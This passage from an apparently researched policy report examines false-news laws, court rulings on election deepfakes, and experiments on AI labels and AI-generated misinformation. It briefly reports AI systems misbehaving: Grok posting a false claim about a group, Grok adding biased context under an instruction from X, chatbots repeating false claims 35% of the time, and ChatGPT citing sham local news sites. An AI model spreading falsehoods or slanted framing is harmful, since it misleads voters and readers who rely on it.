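3. **Necessity.** The government must identify a specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and that threat. It must also use the least restrictive measure that works, and the penalty must be proportionate.

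The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a restriction on speech only if it is clearly set out in law, serves an aim the treaty lists, and is necessary to that aim. A law that punishes anyone who publishes "false news" fails all three tests. It doesn't tell publishers which errors count. Suppressing falsehood is not one of the listed aims, as Irene Khan, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in a 2021 report on disinformation. The law is also broader than necessary because it covers a wrong football score as well as a false evacuation order. In 2017 the UN rapporteur and three regional counterparts declared that countries should abolish general bans on false news.

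A narrower offence is easier to justify, such as knowingly publishing a false report that drinking water is unsafe, with intent to cause panic. People can understand such a law, and it protects public health. Whether it is necessary depends on the penalty and on whether a prompt correction would have been enough. It would not cover the careless operator in the reservoir story, and a prison sentence for him would be hard to defend as proportionate.

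On necessity alone, a correction order like Singapore's does better under the test than the criminal penalties that are more common elsewhere. Singapore's law looks weaker on legality, since a minister can act to protect public confidence in the government. But the test does not bind Singapore, which has not joined the treaty, or China, which signed it without ratifying it, and these are two of the countries where it would matter most.

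### American courts and plain falsehood

US courts start from a position harder on governments. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, a lie that the Stolen Valor Act made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

The six justices rejected the government's argument that false statements have no constitutional protection, but disagreed about how much such statements have. Four of them, led by Anthony Kennedy, thought the state could generally punish lies only in established categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury, and that public correction could deal with boasts like this one. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less strict test. Breyer observed that laws against lies about crimes or catastrophes usually require proof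 that serious public harm was foreseeable. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower version of the law that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

The reservoir story is closer to the lies about catastrophes that Breyer discussed than to a false boast about a medal. An American state could probably punish someone who invented the contamination to start a panic, if prosecutors proved that serious harm was foreseeable, but it could not punish someone just because the story was false.

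The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in The Washington Times (2024) that the justices did not give lies the same protection as true speech. "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," he said.

#### False claims about who can vote

A more recent ruling concerns lies meant to keep people from voting, which are among the easiest falsehoods to justify banning. In the 60 days before an election, Minnesota prohibits knowingly spreading materially false information with the intent to stop someone from voting. Minnesota Voters Alliance, a campaign group, argues publicly that felons still under supervision after prison cannot legally vote, although state law allows them to.

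In August 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed with a trial judge who had thought Minnesota could criminalise knowingly false statements intended to keep somebody from voting. Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, explained that fraud is unprotected because a listener relies on the lie and is harmed by it. Minnesota's offence requires only that the speaker know the statement is false and intend to keep somebody from voting, whether or not anyone believes it. Stras also found no long tradition of banning false statements about voting, as there is for fraud and defamation.

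The facts were unusually good for the speakers. The Alliance relied on a clause in the state constitution and the government relied on a statute, so the dispute was partly about how to read the law. There would be no such dispute over an AI-written article that gave the wrong date for an election. A state would still have to justify punishing it, but would be much more likely to succeed. Civil-liberties groups were also divided on the case, with the American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch filing a brief in support of the government.

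### State bans on election deepfakes

By December 2025, 26 US states had laws on political deepfakes or deceptive media, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). Federal judges have since ruled against Hawaii's and Montana's laws, and had already ruled against California's.

California's case began with a video by Christopher Kohls, a political commentator who used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice during the 2024 campaign. The state's AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" audio or video about a candidate or an election sue over it. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. The law did not cover written text, such as a chatbot's article about a candidate.

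Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He still found the law unconstitutional, for reasons that match several of the critics' claims:

- It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate, but not equally false ones that flattered her.
- People who had suffered no harm could sue, even over a repost.
- Whether a fake harms a candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. A fake video in which she calls for open borders may please her supporters and anger everyone else.
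- The state's own lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the Harris video.
- The disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and a compulsory label "would kill the joke".

The judge also thought California had failed to show that less restrictive methods would not work. The state's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts, and the chatbot Grok already offered large-scale fact-checking. Grok is a poor example, because in the same month as the ruling it posted the claim about Campact that a Hamburg court later ordered xAI to stop making.

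The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California. According to the judge, the privacy group compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials or using somebody's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". His order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement of the law. Other Californians would have to defend themselves if the state pursued them, though they could cite his reasoning.

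#### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she found it discriminated by content and speaker. She also objected that the law did not require actual harm and let enforcers assess risk using their own value judgments.

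Montana's *SB 25* (Montana Legislature, 2025) covers AI fakes in election advertising that a campaign or committee "knew or should have known" were fake. A political committee mailed voters altered pictures of two Republican legislators, waving a pride flag and wearing a button with pronouns on it (Drew, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). The legislators complained and the committee sued. On the eve of the hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator decided the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to a press release by the committee's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026). A month later the judge ruled for the committee on First Amendment grounds (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates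 First Amendment*).

The committee won, but it had faced official complaints for months over mailers that the regulator eventually accepted as satire. Those complaints are better evidence of a chilling effect than most plaintiffs can offer.

Minnesota's law, which forbids sharing a realistic fake within 90 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result, remains in force, though no court has upheld it on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces an appeals court's reasons for refusing to suspend it. The court found that Kohls, one of the two plaintiffs, could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, and the statute does not treat labelled parody as a deepfake. He argued that the law would frighten others out of sharing his videos, but he had no evidence that anyone had held back,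 and his Harris video had more than 240,000 reposts. The other plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, could sue because she had reposted the video without a label, but she had waited 16 months to do so and had voted for the law.

X Corp.'s separate challenge also had an early setback. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reports that the company had not shown that the law could harm it. The two cases may now proceed together, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

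### India, Mongolia and Uganda

The Bombay High Court ruled directly on whether officials may judge claims about themselves. In 2023 India amended its internet rules to let a central government unit identify online content about the government's own business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such content up risked losing its hosting immunity. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media groups challenged the rule.

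Two judges disagreed in January 2024, and a third, A. S. Chandurkar, ruled against the government that September. He found the rule's terms vague and objected that the government would be the sole judge of claims about itself. He also held that the state has no duty to ensure that citizens receive only true information, and saw no justification for a rule that applied online but not in print. He expected the rule to chill lawful speech because platforms would want to keep their immunity.

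India's Supreme Court had suspended the unit in March 2024, while the case was under way. Abbas and colleagues, who follow developments up to August 2026, still treat the provision as invalid. But the ruling left in place officials' separate power to issue removal orders.

In November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down the country's criminal offence of spreading false information. Abbas and colleagues discuss the decision alongside the Bombay ruling as a setback for official efforts to determine what is true. But the two laws worked differently. In a criminal case a prosecutor makes the accusation and a court decides whether the statement was false, so the Mongolian ruling is better evidence against broad offences than against fact-checking by ministries.

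Uganda's Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act of 2022 made it a crime to spread false information, with a specific provision for people who did so under a disguised or false identity. In March 2026 the Constitutional Court declared the whole Act void because parliament had not made sure it had a quorum when it passed the Act. The ruling therefore does not support the free-speech argument on false news, and parliament could adopt the same text again with a quorum. The court separately held that the country's criminal-libel provisions were unconstitutional.

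These cases are few, and other courts have ruled differently. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the correction orders, and Turkey's Constitutional Court refused to annul an offence in November 2023 that critics regard as one of the clearest threats to journalists.

### Prosecutions and imprisoned journalists

In October 2022, Turkey amended its criminal code to make it an offence to publicly spread false information about national security, public order or public health, in a way that could disturb the peace and with the sole aim of causing anxiety, fear or panic. The offence carries one to three years in prison, and the penalty rises by half if the person hides their identity.

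Those words fit the Article 19(3) list quite well, and they include a demanding mental element. As written, the offence is narrower than many false-news laws. But before the law passed, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that the offence was disproportionate and would encourage self-censorship ahead of the 2023 elections.

One early defendant was Sinan Aygül, a journalist in the eastern province of Bitlis. In December 2022 he posted an allegation that police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a 14-year-old girl, then withdrew it and apologised for not checking it with the authorities. He spent several days in custody, and in February 2023 a court sentenced him to ten months in prison. He admitted carelessness, but his retraction and apology suggest that causing panic was not his sole aim. The law's sole-aim requirement could protect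 defendants only if prosecutors and judges were willing to apply it.

Russia's laws show how far such powers can go. On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament passed and President Vladimir Putin signed amendments that punish "unreliable information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. Companion provisions punish "discrediting" the armed forces. Three weeks later lawmakers extended both offences to cover the work of other state bodies abroad, and in March 2023 they added volunteers fighting for Russia.

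The authorities have prosecuted more than 10,000 people under these laws, but that figure overstates the number of false-news prosecutions because it includes discrediting cases, in which prosecutors don't have to show that a statement was false. The most serious sentences are for the false-information offence. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor, received seven years in July 2022 for objecting to a children's drawing competition while children were dying in Ukraine. A Justice Ministry expert had testified that the only factual claim in his speech was that children had been killed, and the rest was opinion.

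Russia's laws silenced people who never faced a charge. More than 150 journalists left the country within three days, and the independent channel TV Rain went off the air. Prosecutors also treat a post that remains online as a continuing offence, so people can face charges for posts they published before the law existed. Russians who wanted to comply therefore had to check their old posts as well as their new ones.

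Malaysia is better evidence than Russia for the claim that powers outlast the governments that create them, because its law remained after the government changed. In Russia, the government that wrote these laws is the one that abuses them, and it had other ways to imprison critics.

The Committee to Protect Journalists counts journalists in prison on 1 December each year. It found one held on false-news charges in 2012 and 34 in 2020, about 12% of that year's total of 274. Roughly two-thirds of the 274 faced charges of acting against the state, such as terrorism. Many governments that jail reporters for false news would find another charge if the offence disappeared. The 2020 figure may understate the present number because it predates the Russian and Turkish laws. The committee counted more than 300 journalists in prison on all charges at the end of 2025.

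### The link between strong powers and low freedom scores

Abbas and colleagues tested whether less free countries give themselves stronger powers. They scored each instrument from 0 to 20, based on the subjects it covers and the powers it grants, with five points for imprisonment, three for fines, two for removal and one for correction. They then compared each country's highest score with its rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties.

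Across 132 countries, the correlation between freedom and the power score was -0.35, so less free countries tend to have stronger powers, but only loosely. Differences in freedom account for roughly 12% of the variation in the score. Its correlations with political stability (-0.21), the rule of law (-0.19) and regulatory quality (-0.15) were weaker.

Even the 12% is difficult to interpret. Freedom House marks countries down for restricting speech, so a harsh false-news law can lower the rating it is compared with. The national scores also leave out the EU's Digital Services Act and American state laws, which makes many of the freest countries look less active than they are. The scores measure legal powers rather than how often they are used. Singapore has strong powers and has never used several of them, while Turkey's offence would earn the same moderate score for penalties whether prosecutors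 brought ten cases or ten thousand.

The researchers do not claim that either factor causes the other. Both sides of the debate could misuse the figure, which shows neither that false-news laws make countries less free nor that strong powers are harmless in free countries.

### What defenders of regulation reply

The best legal argument for defenders of state power over misinformation is that a government can violate people's rights by doing nothing. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, three former British members of parliament complained that the state had not properly investigated or prevented Russian interference in elections. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2025 that Britain had not violated their rights, because it had responded with inquiries and new laws. But the judges also held that states should not remain passive when they have evidence of a threat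 to their democratic processes.

Governments do have this duty, but it does little to justify letting ministers rule on what is true. The court left governments wide discretion over how to meet it, and the British measures it considered included duties on platforms and foreign interference offences. A country could meet the duty without letting officials declare statements false.

Defenders of these state powers also point out that if governments stay out, the owners of a few platforms will keep deciding what people see, and voters cannot remove them. That is a stronger reason to regulate how platforms decide and create a right of appeal than to hand the same decisions to a minister, who can add criminal penalties to the power he takes over.

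#### Narrower laws in court

The more promising reply is to write narrower laws that cover only realistic fakes of named people, since evidence can usually settle whether a person said or did what a fake shows. Even so, California, Hawaii and Montana all lost in court with laws of roughly this kind. The first two lost mainly because their laws also required a judgement about whether a fake might harm a campaign.

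Mendez suggested that a state could more safely limit the ban to fakes that actually interfere with voting, to false claims about the time, place or manner of voting, or to lawsuits by candidates who had suffered harm. The Minnesota Voters Alliance decision casts some doubt on the second option, at least in the seven states its court covers, because Stras would make the government justify even that ban.

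Laws about intimate images have a better record in court, and they protect an identifiable victim without asking anybody to weigh political effects. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have all upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Bans aimed at fabricated pictures are newer. Minnesota passed a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, and xAI asked a federal court to block it three days before it took effect in August 2026. In the *xAI TRO Order* (2026), the court refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, so the refusal is not evidence that the ban is constitutional.

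Platform laws have a clean court record in the count by Abbas and colleagues, but that count omits American states. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and Judge Mendez struck it down in August 2025. He relied on Section 230 and, as Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes, gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments.

California has asked a federal appeals court to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X argues that the state is forcing it to adopt a government system for regulating political content. The free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom support the challengers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The briefs were complete by March 2026, and no decision appears to have been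 reported by early December.

### Do the claims apply to marking and platform duties?

Since these duties are the main alternatives to letting officials rule on truth, it matters which of the four claims they escape.

| Claim | Duties to mark AI output | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms give no fair warning | Partly, as with "substantially composed" in New York's bill | Yes, where the duty is to reduce a risk to "civic discourse" |
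| Officials judge claims about themselves | No, they check only for the mark | Seldom under risk duties, but yes under removal orders like India's |
| People silence themselves | Hardly, for a hidden mark; more so for a visible label on satire | Yes, through companies that remove too much |
| Powers outlast the government | Yes, if the mark can help identify the user, as in China | Yes, because a new government may appoint a more political regulator |

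The most serious of the four objections is that officials would judge their own critics. Duties to mark AI-generated content avoid this problem. An inspector who finds no watermark in an article accusing a minister of corruption can fine the developer, but the fine would be the same if the article had praised the minister. A hostile government could still enforce these duties selectively by inspecting its critics more often.

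In the United States, compulsory labels also face the constitutional objection that R Street raised to New York's FAIR News Act. Mendez strengthened that objection when he held, citing a 2024 appeals court ruling for X, that even a pure transparency rule must meet the strictest test if it compels noncommercial speech. Duties on developers may survive such challenges better. A federal court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision. Because the law concerns training data rather than watermarks, it only hints at how judges would treat a marking duty.

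Platform duties avoid the objection less fully than marking duties do, as a true version of the reservoir story shows. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply, and residents began to complain. In July 2015 a spokesman for the state's environment agency told anyone worried about lead that they could relax. By October officials had admitted that the water was contaminated. A marking duty would have required only a watermark on an AI-written article warning about Flint's water. A platform with a duty to limit false health alarms would have had to decide whether the warning was false, and in the summer of 2015 the state's official position was that it was.

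## How much harm AI-generated news does, and whether labels help readers

Heavy penalties for AI-generated news are hard to justify if it does little harm, and requiring labels achieves little if readers ignore or misread them. The evidence on labels is much better than the evidence on harm, because researchers can show a label to one group and not another, but they can't observe the same election with and without the fakes.

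### How much AI-generated news there is

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" when it last updated its count on 17 March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. If growth has continued at that pace, the total is now roughly 5,600 to 7,300.

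NewsGuard lists a site if AI produced a significant share of its content, the site does not disclose this, and its layout makes it look like ordinary journalism, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. A site could meet all three conditions without publishing anything false. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total. NewsGuard's analysts check the sites that detection software flags and remove false alarms, which may explain part of the gap.

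The number of sites is a poor guide to how many people read them. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web, but that people wrote 86% of those ranking in Google's search results. Such shares also depend on which pages researchers count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which covers 71 snapshots of the web from January 2019 to August 2026, includes only pages with at least 500 characters of readable text. This excludes 42% of the captured pages, including any whose only text is a false claim the length of a caption.

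A few AI-run publishers claim large audiences. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, describe a company that bought struggling but legitimate news sites and filled them with AI articles under the names of invented writers. Its owners claim 50 million page views a month, about 17 times the audience of the reservoir story, but page views don't measure how many readers believed the articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in a follow-up that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by 30 September, two weeks after their investigation appeared.

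### Whether readers believe AI-written falsehoods

Early experiments found that AI was slightly better than people at misleading readers. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) describes a study by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They scored 0.92 out of 1 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on those by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 could also write highly persuasive propaganda articles. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best output, the articles were sometimes as persuasive as real propaganda.

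Newer experiments show that readers both believe false stories and doubt true ones. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged 75.1% of false items written by AI but only 65.8% of true ones, so they doubted accurate stories more often than they believed invented ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 67 papers that found the same tendency.

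Local knowledge may not protect readers. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South African participants were better than others at recognising true news about their country but worse at spotting fake news about it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers attribute both results to greater trust. The evidence is preliminary, but it matters for a false story about a town's water, since the town's residents have the most to lose from believing it.

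The models in these experiments are far behind the best ones available in December 2026, so the results probably understate how convincing AI text can be. People taking a survey about fake news are also more alert than people scrolling through a feed.

AI text can also change opinions. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people have firm views, so a false story about a well-known politician would probably move opinion less.

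### Why sceptics expect little harm

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits the spread of false news more than supply does. False stories were plentiful and cheap to produce long before chatbots, and most of their readers already wanted to believe them. On this view, an additional false story about a politician mostly competes with existing ones for the same audience.

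Sceptics add that fakes rarely need AI to succeed, because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found that about 6% involved generative AI.

Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during the major elections of 2024. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) found AI-generated material in about 1% of a sample of viral WhatsApp messages from India. Meta had a commercial interest in a low number. Fact-checkers also recognise a fake picture more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot, so these figures may miss some AI-written text.

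### What cheap text and AI summaries change

The sceptics' figures are now about two years old. O'Leary (2026), writing for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in *What's the harm?*, describes AI fakes as a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate. Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people had seen tens of millions of times. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent or harmful items, so the study cannot show what share of all false news involves AI. No comparable measurement of the 2026 elections appears to have been published as of early December.

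The best field evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from 2023. Until September that year, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word, then began using AI to rewrite them with a political slant. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busiest earlier period, it covered a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the older ones. The site also changed its sources around the same time, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

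The operation used most of those articles to make the site look like a real newspaper, then planted more than a dozen invented stories on it. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. AI made the filler articles cheap to produce, and counting only false AI-written stories would miss that advantage. In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants correctly identified the origin of only 44.6% of accurate AI-written items, which suggests that this tactic can work.

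Chatbots can also give an obscure site an audience. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that promoted candidates in competitive US House races. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 test answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published just 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

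The test was small, and the reports do not establish that the articles were false or that AI wrote them. But the test weakens the argument that people see propaganda because they seek it out, since a voter who asks a chatbot a neutral question is not looking for it. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so companies can limit the problem through design.

AI can also influence public debate without anyone publishing a false story. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how opinions spread through real social networks when an AI system edits or explains people's posts. Small biases in the system grew as people influenced one another. They also tested the feature on X that lets Grok explain a post. Grok more often added supporting context to posts that opposed abortion, which they traced to one instruction from X. The study only simulated the spread of opinion, but if this happens in practice,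 false-news laws would not address it.

AI has increased the supply of cheap text that looks like news, but nobody has shown a matching rise in the number of people who believe false stories. This is a better argument for imposing duties on those who publish or distribute AI text in bulk than for imprisoning ordinary people who post it, since one post usually does little harm. Some single posts do more, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market in 2023. A false report about drinking water could also do serious harm, because people may act on it within hours.

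### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

An "AI-generated" label describes how a news item was made, but readers also treat it as a clue to whether the item is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed people true and false headlines, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. The label lowered belief in all of them because readers assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article without supervision. The label no longer made readers more sceptical when they were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

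*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI images that had circulated on social media. Every label lowered belief in the posts, but "Manipulated" lowered it about twice as much as "AI-Generated". The "AI-Generated" label barely changed how willing people were to share the posts. The study included no accurate posts, so it does not show whether labels help people tell true from false.

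Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on both accurate and false posts, and found that labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. When posts had AI images, labels helped people with false claims but also made them doubt true ones. Labelling also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with real, unlabelled photographs.

Labels have even less effect on what readers think about the subject of an article. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page, and told half of them that ChatGPT had generated it. That half rated the article slightly less accurate but supported the policy just as much as the others did. Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion,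 although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed the label.

| Experiment | Participants | What carried the label | Effect of the label on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 people in the US and UK | True and false headlines | Down 2.7 percentage points; a "False" label lowered it by 9.3 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579 Americans, late 2023 | Misleading AI images | Down 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations across all labels; 0.14 for "AI-Generated" in the first experiment |
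| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults, mid-2024 | One policy article | Down 0.16 on a five-point accuracy scale |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans, 2024 | AI-written policy messages | No significant change in perceived accuracy |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU, April 2025 | Posts with AI images | Correct judgements of false posts up from 82.1% to 84.9%; fewer correct judgements of true posts |

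If the last result held for the reservoir story, 537,000 of its three million viewers (17.9%) would believe it without a label, and 453,000 would believe it with one. Sparing 84,000 people a false alarm is worthwhile for one line of text, but most of the people who would have been fooled without the label still would be. The real effect could be smaller, since the participants knew that their task was to spot false claims.

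In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, a "False" label had more than three times the effect of an AI label. In Wittenberg's second experiment, a label saying that an image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Someone has to decide which stories deserve such warnings, whereas a law can require plain AI labels without a ruling on truth, but those labels help readers least.

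One alternative to labels is a prompt that reminds people to think about accuracy before they share something. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 1,393 people in which such a prompt encouraged checking and reduced their intention to share health misinformation. A platform can show the prompt without judging whether a story is true. The review also describes a study in which the label "AI-written" made messages less persuasive, whether a person or AI had written them. If the water company labelled a denial written by a chatbot, the label could make the denial less persuasive.

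#### Whether unlabelled stories gain credibility

If readers come to expect labels on AI content, they may trust content without them. Höltervennhoff's team found this effect for false claims with real photographs, but Altay and Gilardi found none for headlines. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling by social media platforms, cites other research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled misleading AI content.

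This would be a serious problem if many publishers ignored a labeling law, because honest outlets would lose some trust by labeling their AI articles, while the operator of the reservoir site could skip the label and look more reliable by comparison.

### How much detail a news outlet should give

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues showed readers short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some readers saw a one-line note about the use of AI. Others saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, promised that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers recruited 40 people but analysed only 34, excluding six who had been told to read the notes but did not notice or read them in at least one session.

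One-line notes barely changed readers' trust. Detailed notes lowered trust, but the drop was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, which scored 9.2 out of 15 with a detailed note and 9.9 with none. Half of the readers would have subscribed to the outlet when there was no note, compared with 44% after one-line notes and 28% after detailed ones. Readers also asked to see an article's source more often when the article had a note, though they usually said they asked because the topic interested them.

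The results are weak evidence for a general rule. The sample was small, and the session without notes always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) draws on the same 34 people, so it is not an independent test. It adds the participants' suggestions for better notes, such as a short label with a button that opens the details, and warns that readers may scroll past long disclosures.

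Despite the drop in trust, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed note, and 24 wanted governments to regulate disclosure. They may have wanted to know when to be careful. Lower trust harms an outlet when an editor has checked the article, as the detailed notes stated, but it is the right response to an article nobody has read. The EU requires a label only on unreviewed text, which reduces the harm to careful outlets.

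The kind of detail probably matters as well as the amount. Altay and Gilardi describe an earlier American study in which people trusted articles less when a label said AI had written them, but the drop was much smaller when they could see a list of the AI's sources. Readers can check a list of sources but not a promise of human review.

### Why the experiments disagree, and what would settle it

The wording of the labels explains some of the conflict between these findings. Gallegos's team told people that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which may have reassured them, while Wang's team named only ChatGPT. The type of content matters too. A picture seems to prove that an event happened, so learning that AI made it removes that proof. Text doesn't offer such proof, which may be why labels on pictures and headlines affected unlabelled items differently.

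The participants also differed. Gallegos recruited from an online panel whose members know AI text fairly well, whereas Wang's team used a random sample of the British public. Wang's team found that the label lowered perceived accuracy less among participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI. Labels may therefore have less effect as people get used to AI. Most of the data date from 2023 to early 2025, before the EU's duty to label AI text applied.

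Perhaps the biggest gap is between what people say in surveys and what they do. Wittenberg's participants said an AI label would hardly change what they shared, but *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two studies from 2026 in which labelled content got less engagement. If that holds for news, publishers that obey a labelling law will lose readers to those that don't, and voluntary labelling will stay rare.

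A field experiment on a large platform could resolve much of this. The platform would show users true and false AI-written local news, randomly choose which users see labels, and vary how many of the AI stories are labeled. It would record what people clicked and shared, and ask a sample of them several days later what they believed. The experiment would need about 2,750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 2.8 points in Höltervennhoff's experiment, if each person judged one false story. A platform with millions of users could recruit that many in an hour. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to request data from the largest platforms, but it does not require platforms to run such an experiment.

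## Which party can prevent or detect a false AI-generated story

Many liability rules follow the principle that the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the least cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". For example, a carmaker pays for faulty brakes partly because it can test them in the factory more cheaply than drivers can test their own. Under the same principle, nobody should have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

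For the reservoir story, the easiest precaution was a ten-minute phone call from the site's operator to the water company. If the three million people who saw the item had each checked it for five minutes instead, it would have taken them 250,000 hours in total. But the principle only works if the law can reach the cheapest avoider, and the operator may live abroad or have no money. He also runs only one site, whereas a precaution by a developer or a platform can cover thousands.

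### How often chatbots get the news wrong

A developer cannot verify every answer its model gives, but it can make the model repeat and invent fewer falsehoods. NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began searching the web and treating unreliable sites as credible. Counting only the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the title suggests.

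The rate was still more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten false claims, so one chatbot's score can vary widely. The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with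 significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Yet it had the second-lowest error rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, since a chatbot can reject a hoax and still credit a true story to the wrong newspaper.

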